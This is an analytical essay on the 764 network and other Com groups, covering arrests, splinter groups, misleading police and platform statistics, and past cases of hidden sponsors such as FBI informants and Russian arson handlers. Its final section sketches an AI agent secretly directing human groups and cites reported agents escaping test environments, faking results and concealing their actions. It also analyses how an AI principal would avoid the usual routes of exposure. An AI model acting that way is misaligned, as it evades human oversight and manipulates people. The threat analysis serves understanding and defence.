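Police arrested Bradley Cadenhead on 25 August 2021, when 764 was at most about a year old. He pleaded guilty to nine counts of possessing child abuse material, and in 2023 a Texas judge sentenced him to 80 years in prison.

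According to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic research network, 764 then broke up into smaller groups with names such as Court, Kaskar, Harm Nation and Leak Society. Its researchers also noticed people from 764 in the new groups. They count CVLT among the fragments, but CVLT is older than 764 and Cadenhead came from it, so some members may have gone back to a name they already knew.

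In his complaint against Prasan Nepal, Rust describes the same history as continuous. He says the group kept its core members, methods and goals while it changed its name, moved between channels and produced offshoots. That account suited a complaint about a single enterprise, but Nepal's involvement from the group's founding to 2025 supports it.

The 80-year sentence was as likely as any penalty to frighten the remaining members into stopping. Nepal almost certainly knew about it, but he carried on for nearly two more years, with more caution about child abuse material in the chats. One man's reaction is weak evidence about deterrence in general, though his mattered more to 764 than most members' did.

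US prosecutors say Nepal took over, while others name a young Romanian known as Riley. Both accounts may be right if the two men ran different chats, or the same one at different times. The table lists people whom officials or reporters have described as leaders of 764 or of a splinter group.

| Person | Role | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley Cadenhead, Texas | Founder | 80 years in prison |
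| "Riley", Romania | Cadenhead's successor, by some accounts | Three years in prison |
| Richard Densmore, Michigan | Ran the splinter group Sew3r | 30 years in prison |
| Baron Cain Martin, Arizona | Alleged leader | Arrest in late 2024, on 29 charges |
| Chavez, San Antonio | Leader, by the Justice Department's account | Guilty plea to racketeering |
| Prasan Nepal, North Carolina | Leader from 2021 to 2025 | Guilty plea in October 2026 |
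| Leonidas Varagiannis, Greece | Alleged co-leader of 764 Inferno | Awaiting trial |

"Leader" is an imprecise word here. The Justice Department's *‘764’ Extremist Group Leader Pleads Guilty to RICO, Child Exploitation Charges* calls Chavez a leader in its headline but a member in its first sentence. CyberScoop reports that Martin allegedly joined 764 as early as 2019. Every account of the group's founding puts it later, so somebody is probably also using the name for an earlier group.

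With this many leaders, no single arrest could have stopped everyone who used the name. For the same reason, a hidden principal could not have controlled them all through one leader. Someone who controlled Densmore would have had Sew3r and perhaps nothing else, and would have lost it when police arrested Densmore.

These groups also change much faster than courts work. The Justice Department says a judge will sentence Kaleb Merritt, a CVLT member, in January 2027. Two of his co-defendants pleaded guilty in late 2025, and a third is in custody in France while the United States seeks his extradition. Merritt's sentencing will come about six years after Cadenhead left CVLT's circle to start 764.

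### The arrests of April 2025

The FBI arrested Nepal in North Carolina on 22 April 2025, and Greek police arrested Varagiannis in Thessaloniki about a week later. The Justice Department quoted Attorney General Pam Bondi as promising to "dismantle every part of their operation".

Rust's affidavit says that Varagiannis joined 764 in December 2023, and it dates his alleged joint enterprise with Nepal from about January 2024. *From Sexual Exploitation to Terror Tactics* overstates this period when it summarises the complaint as saying that the two men jointly ran 764's private channel from late 2020 until March 2025. Nepal led the group for much longer than Varagiannis. Infobae, relaying the Justice Department, says Nepal joined in early 2021, became the main leader after Cadenhead's arrest that August and stayed in that position until April 2025.

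Nepal pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiracy to sexually exploit a child, which spared him the possible life sentence the original charge carried. Reports conflict on his sentencing date. ABC News' *Leader of extremist '764' network pleads guilty to sexually exploiting children* (2026) gives May 2027, but Infobae and the Indian news agency IANS, in *US extremist network leader pleads guilty*, give 5 March 2027. The March date is more likely to be right, since Infobae attributes it to the Justice Department.

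The plea spares his victims a trial, but no jury will hear the prosecution's full case about how 764 worked. Varagiannis's trial may be the only public test of that evidence. IANS reports that he is in Grevena Prison in northern Greece and is expected to stand trial in the country on charges of child abuse material and participation in a criminal organisation. The United States asked Greece to extradite him, but he resisted, arguing that he lived in Greece and Greek courts should try him. If the Greek court examines who organised 764 Inferno, it might ask whether anyone ranked above its two administrators. It may instead establish only that he was one of them.

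Crimes in 764's name continued after the two arrests. The best evidence is the case of Erik Madison, a 20-year-old member from Maryland, because the dates of his crimes are known. The Washington Times (2026), citing court documents, reports that he offended from November 2024 to November 2025, so more than half of that period came after Nepal's arrest. He sexually exploited at least ten girls, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Violent Extremist Network “764” Member Pleads Guilty to Sexually Exploiting Minors*. He may never have dealt with Nepal or Varagiannis, in which case their arrests gave him no reason to stop.

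Later arrests are weaker evidence of regrouping, since an arrest in 2026 can be for a crime committed in 2024. In June 2026, Newsbomb's *Από το Roblox στα χέρια του FBI* reported that Greek police had arrested two 17-year-olds over 764, one in Crete and one in Thessaloniki. The article's summary says that Greek police and the FBI had already dismantled the network. In August, South African police arrested a 16-year-old near Cape Town after an FBI tip, according to Daily Maverick (2026). He faces 11 charges. Neither report says when the teenagers joined or whether they knew anyone from Nepal's circle.

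### What a platform can remove

Discord usually banned Cadenhead's accounts within about a day, and he usually opened new ones. The company mostly relied on users to report him. The bans delayed him and perhaps lost him some contacts, but only his arrest stopped him.

His case shows why a company's removal figures are a poor measure of how many offenders have left. Companies can count accounts, channels or pieces of content rather than people. If someone opens a new account every day for a year and the company bans each one, it will report 365 removals while the same person remains active. The total might rise because the company acts faster, because offenders are more persistent, or because there are more of them. Child-safety totals also usually cover the whole platform, and most of the accounts in them will have nothing to do with the Com.

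Platforms can also moderate only part of what these groups do. CyberScoop, reporting a talk by Allison Nixon, says criminals own and operate most of the websites that host the Com's activity, although much of the content later appears on commercial social media. Other accounts instead place the Com mainly on Discord, Telegram and Roblox. Members may find recruits and victims on those platforms, while platform moderators can't reach the doxing sites and some of the other activity.

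A banned group can return within months. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters opened a Telegram channel in August 2025, and Telegram banned it within days. By November the group had a channel again, and one of its three administrators was Rey, the teenager who claimed to be talking to police. The ban had removed the channel where the group announced its crimes, but the administrators were still free.

Research on Kiwi Farms, an older target, suggests that a removal can still do lasting damage. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) studied how several technology companies tried to force the harassment forum offline in late 2022. The site suffered outages for weeks and some users moved to Telegram. The campaign then lost momentum and most users came back, but activity and traffic ended up at about half their earlier level. The researchers doubted that such efforts would work well unless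 somebody also stopped the people who maintained the site.

Kiwi Farms probably had more to lose from removal than a Com group does. Its users valued a large archive at a known address, and rebuilding it took technical work. A Com chat of thirty people can restart once someone sends round a new link. Because 764 kept its material in vaults, a new chat could start with the old one's collection. But a group that depends on notoriety suffers if its audience can't find it, and losing half the audience may halve the reward.

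### What the police totals count

If the 30 people arrested in the first year of Europol's Project Compass are among the 179 it fully or partly identified, police had some idea who another 149 were but had not arrested them under the project. Some may be too young to prosecute, and others may be known only by a handle and a country. They could start splinter groups, or police could be watching them to learn whom they talk to. Neither we nor a principal could tell from the totals which of these is true.

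The FBI's totals look like a trend until one checks what each of them covers.

| Date | Open investigations | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 250 | 764 and similar networks |
| December 2025 | More than 350 | 764 and other "nihilistic violent extremist" groups |
| September 2026 | More than 500 | "This type of online predation" |
| November 2026 | More than 1,474 | All "nihilistic violent extremism" |

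The first figure comes from an FBI official's interview with ABC News, the second from NCITE and the third from the Los Angeles Times. According to ABC News' report on Nepal's plea, the FBI opened at least 100 more cases in the six months after May. This fits May 2025, since the total had reached 350 by the end of that year, but the report appeared in October 2026, so a reader could take it to mean May 2026.

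The last figure comes from testimony to Congress by the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, reported in IANS's *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026). He said such cases had risen by about 85% during the year. If he meant the number pending, the FBI began 2026 with about 800. NCITE's figure for the month before is less than half that, even though it also covers nihilistic groups other than 764. The two figures almost certainly count different things, so the table isn't evidence that cases involving 764 tripled in two months.

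Even a series with one definition could not show whether the networks were growing. When numbers are steady, the count of open investigations is roughly

*N* × *s* × *T*

where *N* is the number of active offenders, *s* is the share of them whom the FBI starts investigating each year, and *T* is how many years a case stays open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 2,500 offenders, the FBI starts on a tenth of them each year and a case lasts one year. That gives 250 open investigations. The count reaches 500 if the number of offenders doubles, but also if the FBI finds a fifth of them, or if cases take two years. It would reach 500 even if the number of offenders had halved, as long as the FBI had become four times as good at finding them.

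*s* has probably risen. IANS reports that the FBI has set up a unit that combines specialists in terrorism and in crimes against children. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said that arrests connected to 764 rose by nearly 500% in 2025, or almost sixfold. It is more plausible that police started looking harder than that the networks grew sixfold in a year. More publicity also brings police more reports from parents and victims, even if nothing else changes.

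The number of cases can also change with how investigators classify them. The FBI says that some people in these networks want social collapse while others want sex, status or company, and that investigators assess each case individually. An agent who would have opened a child-abuse case in 2023 might now open an extremism case instead. To find out whether the networks are growing, researchers would need a measure that depends less on police effort, such as repeated surveys asking teenagers whether anyone has tried to extort them.

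### Calmer groups and new members

Most of this is compatible with Nixon's claim that groups calm down once they see consequences. She was describing how particular groups react to arrests. Members can stay quiet for a few months and then resume, or leave while others take their places. In the talk she also said there are "really not a lot" of seriously violent members and that "you can throw them in jail".

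Nixon's explanation of why people join the Com gives a reason to doubt that jail would be enough. She said its membership exploded in 2018, after the price of Bitcoin rose twelvefold in 2017, because methods that had made small sums could now make fortunes. For many recruits, she said, fraud is a rational choice when the alternative is an entry-level job and ten roommates. Arrests make fraud riskier but don't improve the alternative, and Nixon thinks better career paths could greatly reduce the numbers. I find this more convincing for the hackers than for 764, where members mostly compete for status.

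Arrests can also make the people left behind less careful. Connor Moucka, the Canadian hacker known as Waifu, has admitted conspiring to extort more than 165 organisations that stored data with the cloud company Snowflake. KrebsOnSecurity's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) reports that immediately after police arrested Moucka in late 2024, his partner Cameron Wagenius posted what he said were call logs belonging to Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Wagenius, a US soldier, had told people online that he was in the army and stationed in South Korea. KrebsOnSecurity published an article tracing his accounts, and the authorities arrested him less than a month later.

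The extortion and boasting continued after the first arrest, but a second arrest soon followed. This is only one pair of hackers, and Wagenius might have been just as reckless without the first arrest. But if partners often react this way, a principal who loses one intermediary has reason to worry about what the others will do next.

764 did not need a hidden principal to rebuild it, and there are simpler explanations for its survival in the public record. Nepal was there from the start and stayed for four years after the founder's arrest, the name was famous, and anyone could copy the methods. A principal could still have helped with any of this.

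### What a disruption costs a hidden principal

How much a principal loses depends on how he directs the group. If he buys individual acts at posted prices, he can go to another seller. If he steers members by praising them, he loses the standing that made his praise worth having and must earn it again in the new chat. A principal who works through a trusted leader loses the most, because police are most likely to arrest leaders.

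A hidden principal could protect his access to the network by using several intermediaries. If a disruption removes each one independently with probability *q*, the chance that he loses all *m* of them is *q*^*m*. When *q* is 50%, a principal with one intermediary has a 50% chance of being cut off, and a principal with three has a 12.5% chance. The real risk with three may be higher, since one seized phone may lead police to all of them. Each intermediary is also another person who might talk. At the leak rate used earlier, 0.2 per person per year over two years, going from one person who knows to three raises the chance of a leak from 33% to 70%, so it is hard for him to protect both his access and his secret.

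A principal behind Nepal would have lost nothing when Cadenhead was arrested, because Nepal stayed. After April 2025 he would have lost his main contact, and probably his second as well if Varagiannis also knew of him. He would have had to find somebody else, though a group that has just reorganised is in some ways easier to enter.

Newcomers have few ways to check who anyone is. 764 keeps "rosters" of members and their ranks, which determine who may use the group's name, but these list people by handle. Nepal alone used at least five handles, including Leather Jacket, Rebirth and KingKrampus. Part of his reputation rests on what *From Sexual Exploitation to Terror Tactics* calls "lore", such as the claim that he designed the first 764 logo. Someone who joined last month can't tell an old member using a new handle from a stranger who has read the same stories.

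According to Rust's complaint, a person using the handle Kills asked on 5 June 2024 to be "recruited back". Members discussed whether his material was good enough, one vouched for him, and he entered Inferno on about 4 July. In the messages Rust quotes, nobody asks who he is. They may have known him already, since he was asking to return, and Rust may have left out a check, since he chose messages that showed crimes. But if they did not check, they learned nothing from his material about who might be behind him.

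Suppose police arrest Heron and the platform deletes the Flamingo Club's chat. Ten members start a new chat and let in ten newcomers. The garden-centre owner joins as Egret and says that Heron always used to ask his advice about streets. The newcomers can't contradict him, but the old members might wonder why they never heard of him. He is most likely to be believed if most of the old members have left, but then the new club has little of the experience that made the first one useful.

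A detective could use the same story. Egret or any of the ten newcomers might be a police officer, and the owner can't check their identities any better than they can check his. He loses the club unless he comes back, which means writing to strangers just after an arrest, when any of them may be keeping the messages for a prosecutor.

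## How hidden sponsors of similar groups came to light

In June 2011, the FBI arrested Hector Monsegur, known as Sabu, who led LulzSec, a small offshoot of the hacking movement Anonymous. The FBI then had a leader whom the group already trusted and who had strong reasons to obey, which is what a hidden principal needs. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hacker who turned on 'Anonymous' to get reduced sentence*, he pleaded guilty, agreed to cooperate and stayed in contact with other hackers as if nothing had happened.

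Cases like his are a better test of whether leaks expose a hidden sponsor than the Com's own feuds are, because someone outside the group really was behind one of its members.

### An informant who could ask but not command

Monsegur's work as an informant stayed secret for less than a year. A press report reposted by Strategic Study India (2014) says that people had known since 2012 that he was an informant, but that prosecutors revealed the extent of his help only in May 2014. They did so to persuade a judge to be lenient. *Government's Notice of Intent to Move* (US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2014) invokes section 5K1.1, which could also shorten a cooperating Com member's sentence. Monsegur faced 21 to 26 years, but the judge sentenced him to the seven months he had already served and a year of supervised release.

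The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York credits him with revealing how many criminal hacking groups worked and with helping the authorities make arrests. One of the hackers he informed on was Jeremy Hammond, then the FBI's top cybercrime target, who received ten years in prison.

It is harder to say how far the FBI directed anyone other than Monsegur. According to the Daily Dot, prosecutors acknowledged that Monsegur tried "at law enforcement direction" to learn Hammond's method of breaking into servers that ran Plesk, a program for managing websites. Hammond said that Monsegur asked him for it many times and that he always refused.

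Showing that an agency directed a group through an informant requires evidence that the agency gave an instruction, the informant passed it on, and another member did something he would not otherwise have done. The Plesk request completed only the first two steps. Other requests may have succeeded, since Monsegur was an influential leader, but his suggestions did not necessarily come from the FBI.

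### Eighteen years as a paid informant

The case of Joshua Sutter, who was on the FBI's payroll, is closer to the Com. He founded the Tempel ov Blood, a group affiliated with the Order of Nine Angles, and published books for the same satanist and neo-Nazi readership. Many Com groups borrow the Order's ideas.

His work for the FBI dates from 2003, when he was arrested after an undercover officer in Philadelphia sold him an unmarked gun. The FBI had since paid him more than $140,000, according to a calculation by lawyers for Kaleb Cole, an alleged leader of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, reported in New York Post's *FBI funded neo-Nazi book publisher, court docs reveal* (2021). Of that, $78,133.20 came after 7 February 2018, along with an advance of $4,378.60 for expenses, so his average pay rose from roughly $4,000 a year to more than $20,000. The lawyers said this later period almost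 entirely coincided with his work on the investigation of Cole.

Cole's lawyers looked into the informant because they wanted the court to throw out evidence from a search of Cole's house, and they described the informant in their motion. The journalist Ali Winston obtained the papers, which do not name Sutter. Vice's *FBI Bankrolled Publisher of Occult Neo-Nazi Books, Feds Claim* calls him the "apparent informant" but says the description leaves little doubt that it is him.

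Others on the far right had suspected Sutter for decades, according to *Joshua Caleb Sutter* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a weak source. If so, their suspicion did not stop him from informing for 18 years.

The payments show that the FBI had a source in this scene, but not that it chose his books or told his followers what to do. Suppose the town's parks department pays Heron, the ringleader of the Flamingo Club, to report each night's streets in advance. Heron still picks the streets himself or gets them from the garden centre. The department would be directing the club only if it got him to change the list, for example by telling him to leave out the mayor's street.

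FBI money may have helped keep Sutter's press in business, which is a serious criticism of the FBI. But even if an agent had commissioned one of the books, the FBI would at most have influenced a teenager in 764 who later took up the book's ideas. Nobody at the FBI could have counted on what he would do with them.

### The Base and its leader in Russia

Rinaldo Nazzaro hid only his name, appearing on a far-right podcast in December 2017 as Norman Spear. Around July 2018 he founded The Base, an American neo-Nazi group that encouraged paramilitary training. The Guardian named him on 23 January 2020, about two years after the podcast. The Daily Beast's *Newspaper Says It Has Identified Shadowy Leader of The Base* lists the Guardian's evidence: information from law enforcement, property records, photographs and sources inside the group. According to UNIAN, the BBC then reported that he was directing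 The Base from St Petersburg.

Vice's *Members of U.S. Neo-Nazi Terror Group Believed Their Leader Was in Russia* dates his members' belief that he was in Russia to October 2018, about three months after the group began. Insiders helped reporters more in this case than in any other, but reporters also needed documents from outside the group to attach a name to the handle.

Nazzaro was an anonymous leader rather than a hidden principal, but his exposure raised the question of whether there was a principal behind him. He lived in Russia with a Russian wife, so he might have been working for Russia. But he had also worked in American national security, and a company linked to him had advertised intelligence analysis for governments and the military, so others could suspect that he was working for the United States. ADL's *Rinaldo Nazzaro* says that followers left because they thought the group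 was a "honeypot", a trap set by police.

No public evidence settles the matter. Counter Extremism Project's *Rinaldo Nazzaro* reports that Nazzaro says he gave up his career when his politics changed and is incapable of "living a lie or a double life". An agent would say the same. The members acted without waiting for proof, so a principal can lose a group to a rumour about him even if it names the wrong government.

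### Dylan Earl and the Wagner Group

British police took three weeks to trace a warehouse fire to the man who had arranged it for a Russian organisation. On 20 March 2024, three young men set fire to two warehouses on an industrial estate in east London, causing about £1.3 million in damage. Companies used the warehouses to send goods to Ukraine, including satellite equipment.

*Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025) sets out who knew what. Dylan Earl, a drug dealer from Leicester, joined a Telegram channel for supporters of the Wagner Group in June 2023. Wagner was a private military company. The Russian leadership took direct control of it that summer, and Britain banned it as a terrorist organisation in September. Earl was soon in touch with two accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, which offered money for "missions". He passed the first mission to Jake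 Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah then recruited two more men.

When the warehouse burned, Earl was the only one of those five who knew the fire was for Russia, so even full confessions from the other four that night would not have revealed Russia's involvement.

The secret still spread quickly. Earl had been telling online contacts that he worked for a private military company. Eight days before the fire, he sent the name of a Telegram channel that served as Wagner's mouthpiece to Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from him. Reeves learned the truth afterwards and boasted about it to a close friend. At least four people therefore knew within weeks, so *k* in the leak formula increased fourfold without the principal choosing it.

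Earl behaved much as Nixon says Com members do. His indiscretion harmed Wagner less than one might expect, because he confided in people who wanted a share. Evans, who had a legal duty to report what he knew, offered to arrange the next attack for £25,000. The judge also found that Earl exaggerated his contacts and experience so obviously that the people behind the Russian accounts seemed to notice. Anyone who heard him mention Wagner therefore had good reason to think he was inventing that connection too.

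Police arrested Earl on 10 April 2024. Detectives found evidence of his contact with Privet Bot and Lucky Strike on his phone, which held 56 gigabytes of data, including 5,702 instant messages, according to Counter Terrorism Policing. Earl had deleted some messages and told Evans to do the same, and investigators never recovered much of what the two had written to each other. The remaining data was enough to convict them and to stop a second plot, against a Russian dissident and his restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair.

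Wagner had also added to the evidence by trying to control Earl. Its representatives thought the arson clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Privet Bot then told Earl that he must get approval for the next fire and give the place and time in advance. This closer supervision put more messages on a phone that police would soon seize. Shapiro did not study this case, but it fits his trade-off between secrecy and control.

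Still, only the organisation was exposed. The court knew the people behind the accounts only by their handles, and the judge remarked that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". Wagner also had not tried very hard to hide from potential recruits. Its mouthpiece had more than 500,000 subscribers and ran at least eight advertisements in 2023 and 2024 inviting people in Europe to write to Privet Bot.

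### The handler saved as "EL Money"

In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a young Ukrainian builder, set fire to a car that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had once owned, and then to the front doors of two homes linked to him. Members of Starmer's family were asleep in one of the homes. Lavrynovych did not know whose house he was burning. The man who ordered the fires used the initials EL, and Lavrynovych had saved him in his phone as "EL Money".

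The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) describes an arrangement that left the participants with almost nothing to reveal about EL, who directed the arson. Lavrynovych had never met EL. He had to film each fire to get paid, and when his helper ran off after filming the car for two seconds, EL sent him back for more footage and paid nothing. The judge called Lavrynovych a "useful idiot" who served a cause he knew nothing about. His accomplice Stanislav Carpiuc gave police a substantially true account in an interview at an airport. Police learned from it who had set the fires, but neither man could tell them who EL was. KCSI's *You attacked the home of a very high-ranking individual* notes that the trial never established EL's identity either.

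EL's own online activity revealed more about him than his recruits could. *The Starmer arson plot* (Davis, 2026), an investigation for the campaign group HOPE not hate, connects him with Direct Action, a set of Telegram channels that claimed to belong to the British far right. The posts were in stilted English, and one included a screenshot showing that its author had written the original in Russian, on an account set to a time zone that covers Moscow. By February 2025, three months before the fires, HOPE not hate had concluded that somebody was almost certainly running the channels from Russia. The warning did not stop EL from using a man he had already recruited to put up posters.

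Reporters then tried to name him. BBC News' *Russia was behind arson attacks targeting PM, BBC reveals* cites "evidence suggesting" that EL is Evgeny Lyukshin, a 23-year-old Russian diplomat. Davis, who worked with the BBC, identifies Lyukshin only as the person behind another account, which had been active in the Direct Action channel, and writes that the identity of whoever ran EL's account may never come out. The Financial Times used Telegram archives, cryptocurrency wallets, court evidence and interviews with officials. It placed EL in Russia and linked him closely to a pro-Kremlin hacking group, according to The Week's *How Starmer arson attacks became a nexus for misinformation*, which also reports the Russian embassy's denial.

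Stezhensky, citing the BBC in *BBC links Russia to sabotage plot targeting property owned by UK PM*, reports that police had neither established who EL was nor found signs that a state was behind the threat. The court's finding that EL instigated the attacks is therefore much firmer than the claim that he worked for Russia. That claim is plausible because two news organisations reached it with partly different evidence, but it has not been tested at a trial, and the identification of EL by name is the weakest part.

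In another case, officials named the handler within weeks. After an explosion damaged a railway in eastern Poland in November 2025, they blamed Yevgeny Ivanov, a Ukrainian who had left the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Ukraine's security service identified his superior as Yury Sizov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The service already had information on Ivanov, because a Ukrainian court had convicted him in his absence of plotting arson attacks with Russian military intelligence. However, Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the service's claim is not a court finding about the railway explosion.

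### What the data on Russia's recruits cover

The fullest count of such recruits comes from two research organisations, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 151 incidents of sabotage and similar attacks in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and roughly nine in ten worked with at least one other person. Almost all acted at least partly for money.

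The update gives no total for arrests. According to DW, the study's first edition, from 2025, counted 110 incidents, of which attackers carried out 89 and authorities foiled 21. Foiled plots are not the same as arrests, and the researchers thought the true number of them was considerably higher, because intelligence services do not always announce them. The problem is much larger in Ukraine. Semafor's *Russia likely culprit in UK arson attacks* says that since 2022 more than 1,100 Ukrainians have been accused of arson, terrorism or sabotage, apparently on Russia's behalf, and that a fifth of them were minors.

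More than half of the 131 perpetrators in the first edition knew exactly whom they were working for, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*. The 2026 update does not repeat that figure for all 172 perpetrators, but it reports that 26 had a clear pro-Kremlin stance and that all but one of those 26 knew they were acting for Russian intelligence. Young recruits often did not know who the real client was. Eleven of the 172 were under 18, and recruiters found them on apps such as TikTok and Telegram, sometimes by presenting tasks as challenges.

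The figures on knowledge may be too high. ICCT cites "the group led by Dylan Earl" as an example of believers, who acted from conviction and approached Russian intelligence themselves. The judge found that Earl's main motive was greed and that the others in the warehouse plot did not know its purpose until afterwards. The discrepancy is small if the researchers counted only Earl, but if they also counted his recruits, they wrongly recorded several men as having known.

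The update does not report how often investigators could name a handler. The naming of Sizov and the dispute over EL show that it happens, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

If even half of Russia's recruits know their employer, then Russia relies on keeping its handlers where European police can't arrest them, not on the recruits' ignorance. When a recruit talks, Russia loses little more than that recruit. Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former foreign minister of Lithuania, told CNN that Russia easily replaces each one it loses with several others hired through Telegram. A state can tolerate this kind of exposure if it is willing to deny everything and carry on, but a principal within reach of the police risks arrest, so he has more reason to keep his intermediaries few and uninformed.

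### Foxtrot, and whether a state stands behind a Com group

States can also hire through a gang that already has its own leaders and recruits. ICCT describes the Foxtrot network in Sweden as one of Iran's "crime-terror assets". It also hypothesises that Russia may have passed some of its Scandinavian operations to Iran, which wanted to win favour in Moscow and could use Foxtrot to carry them out. This would explain why ICCT found relatively few incidents in Scandinavia, despite the region's strong support for Ukraine. The update gives no other evidence for the hypothesis, and the low count could equally mean that investigators there have attributed fewer attacks to Russia.

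If the hypothesis is right, a leak might have to pass through both Foxtrot and Iran before it exposed Russia as the party that wanted the attack. A Foxtrot member who confessed would expose Foxtrot. A leader who confessed might expose Iran, and most people would then think they had found the sponsor and stop looking. Russia would therefore be safer than if it had hired the gang directly.

No credible public evidence in the cases against 764, Scattered Spider or LAPSUS$ shows that a state directed them. The closest is a pair of unsupported claims, Russia's that Ukrainian intelligence is linked to Maniac Murder Cult and Nixon's that some young offenders act for foreign nationals. But 764, Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$ are the best-documented groups, so a smaller group could have a state link that has not come out in court or in the press.

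States recruit in ways that would work on Com members. ICCT describes a case in which a hired arsonist failed to burn a house, and Russian handlers then offered a bounty for it in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Davis found that Direct Action had offered £4,000 to anyone who burned a police car. IRL Com groups sell similar violence, and a teenager who took such a job would probably think he was working for a racist or a rival.

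But nothing in Davis's account connects Direct Action with the Com, and their use of the same method does not show that they have the same sponsor. If a state did buy a single arson through an IRL Com group, it would be a customer of that group, directing it only in the narrow sense of having paid for one act.

### Who did the exposing

The table sorts the cases by the four things a leak can reveal. "Time hidden" is the time from the start of the arrangement or false name to its public exposure. The exceptions are Earl's case, which is counted to his arrest, and the railway case, which is counted from the attack.

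| Case | What the group did | Who a member was | Outside direction | Who the outsider was | Time hidden | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsegur, LulzSec | Yes | Yes | Of him, yes; of the group, not shown | The FBI | Under a year | Disclosure by the authorities |
| Sutter, Tempel ov Blood | In part | Yes | Payment shown, direction not | The FBI | About 18 years | A defence motion and a journalist |
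| Nazzaro, The Base | Yes | Yes | None shown | Nobody shown | About two years | Journalists, with help from insiders and police |
| Earl, London warehouses | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Wagner Group, but no individual | Under ten months | A seized phone |
| EL, Starmer fires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | 21 months until reporters named a suspect | Journalists, in part |
| Ivanov, Polish railway | Yes | Yes, by officials' account | Yes, by officials' account | A named GRU officer, by Ukraine's account | Under seven weeks | A security service |
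| Foxtrot, Sweden | Not specified | Not specified | Alleged | Iran, perhaps for Russia | Unknown | Not settled |

Peers often had suspicions but seldom proved them. They were apparently right about Sutter for years, and members of The Base linked their leader to the right country. Reeves's friend and Evans even had true information. But the sponsors became public only after a reporter or investigator found supporting evidence, such as a property record, a court filing or messages on a phone.

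This weakens the view that quarrelsome members will expose a principal on their own. It is only moderately reassuring for the principal, because reporters can still learn where to look from what members say. The Guardian had sources inside The Base, and a friend who hears a boast can later repeat it to the police.

American court proceedings helped expose both of the FBI's informants. Prosecutors described Monsegur's work because he wanted a shorter sentence, and Cole's lawyers described Sutter's because they wanted to suppress evidence. An American agency with a source in a Com group therefore risks exposure in every prosecution that relies on him. No comparable process obliges the GRU to tell a London court whom it pays, so a foreign service avoids that risk, though its recruits' phones can still end up in evidence.

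### The sponsors nobody found

The table lists only sponsors that somebody found or alleged. It can't show how often sponsors are exposed, because nobody knows how many are missing from it.

ICCT's update added 41 incidents, 29 of which had happened before or during the period that the first edition covered. The first edition had listed 110, so it missed at least 29 of 139, or about one in five. Most of the 29 became public only when an investigation ended or new evidence appeared. ICCT also reports that German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and that they rarely identify the perpetrators. Its own dataset has 15 incidents for Germany in four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the ones that did are mostly missing from the dataset.

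The conflict monitor ACLED tags events as "suspected Russian activity" while listing the attackers as unidentified. Its list is broader than ICCT's but gives less information about who was responsible.

The missing cases also make the known ones misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state hires 200 small groups and tells half of them whom they work for. Investigators trace 60 of the 100 informed groups back to the state, because someone confesses or has the employer's name on his phone, but only 20 of the 100 uninformed ones. A researcher who studies the 80 solved cases will find that 75% of the groups knew their employer, although the true share was 50%, and may conclude that the state is careless about secrecy. The same bias could have raised ICCT's figures on who knew their employer.

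This also affects the times in the table. The table leaves out secrets that people are still keeping, so the average looks shorter than it is. A version compiled in 2020 would have had no row for Sutter, who was then known as a publisher of occult books whom some of his rivals called an informant.

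## What changes if the hidden principal is an AI

None of the known cases against 764, Scattered Spider, LAPSUS$ or Maniac Murder Cult shows an AI system directing a group for its own purposes. Investigators may have missed one, since a hidden AI would leave no more trace in these cases than a hidden state would. We can therefore only infer how such a principal would be exposed, partly from human principals and partly from two incidents in July 2026 in which AI agents did things to outsiders that nobody had asked for. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

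Agents have often acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, documented 44 such incidents in May 2026. Agents broke out of test environments, faked results and tried to hide what they had done. METR was studying agents that companies use internally, so it probably would not have come across one running a chat of teenagers.

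AI could also play a part in a Com group without directing it. If a member of the Flamingo Club asks a chatbot for jokes about flamingos, he is using a tool. If the garden-centre owner has an AI agent write to Heron for him, the agent is an intermediary and the owner is still the hidden principal. But suppose the owner only told the agent to sell more flamingos, and the agent decided by itself to find a club, win over its ringleader and choose the streets. The AI would then be directing people itself, and the owner might not know.

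Heron's chat could look the same whether the owner chose the streets or the agent did. Investigators would need to see the instructions the owner gave the agent to tell the difference, and Heron has never seen those instructions.

### Which routes of exposure remain

A human principal usually has to confide in somebody, who may later quarrel with him. An AI that writes to recruits directly needn't tell anyone what it is. The number of people who know, *k* in the leak formula, could then be zero, which would make the chance that one of them talks zero too. But somebody probably set the agent up and pays for the computer it runs on. That person may look at what it is doing, which would make *k* one.

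Doxing also works less well against an AI, which has none of the old accounts, photographs or parents that doxers look for. The server it runs on has an address, but a rival who wants to send armed police to someone's home has little reason to look for it.

Police can't offer an AI a shorter sentence for cooperating. They can offer one to a human intermediary, but he may know the AI only as an online account.

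| Route | Human principal | AI principal |
|---|---|---|
| A quarrel with someone who knows | Dangerous if he has confided in several people | Absent unless somebody knows it is an AI |
| Doxing | Can reveal his name, though seldom his role | Finds an account with no person behind it |
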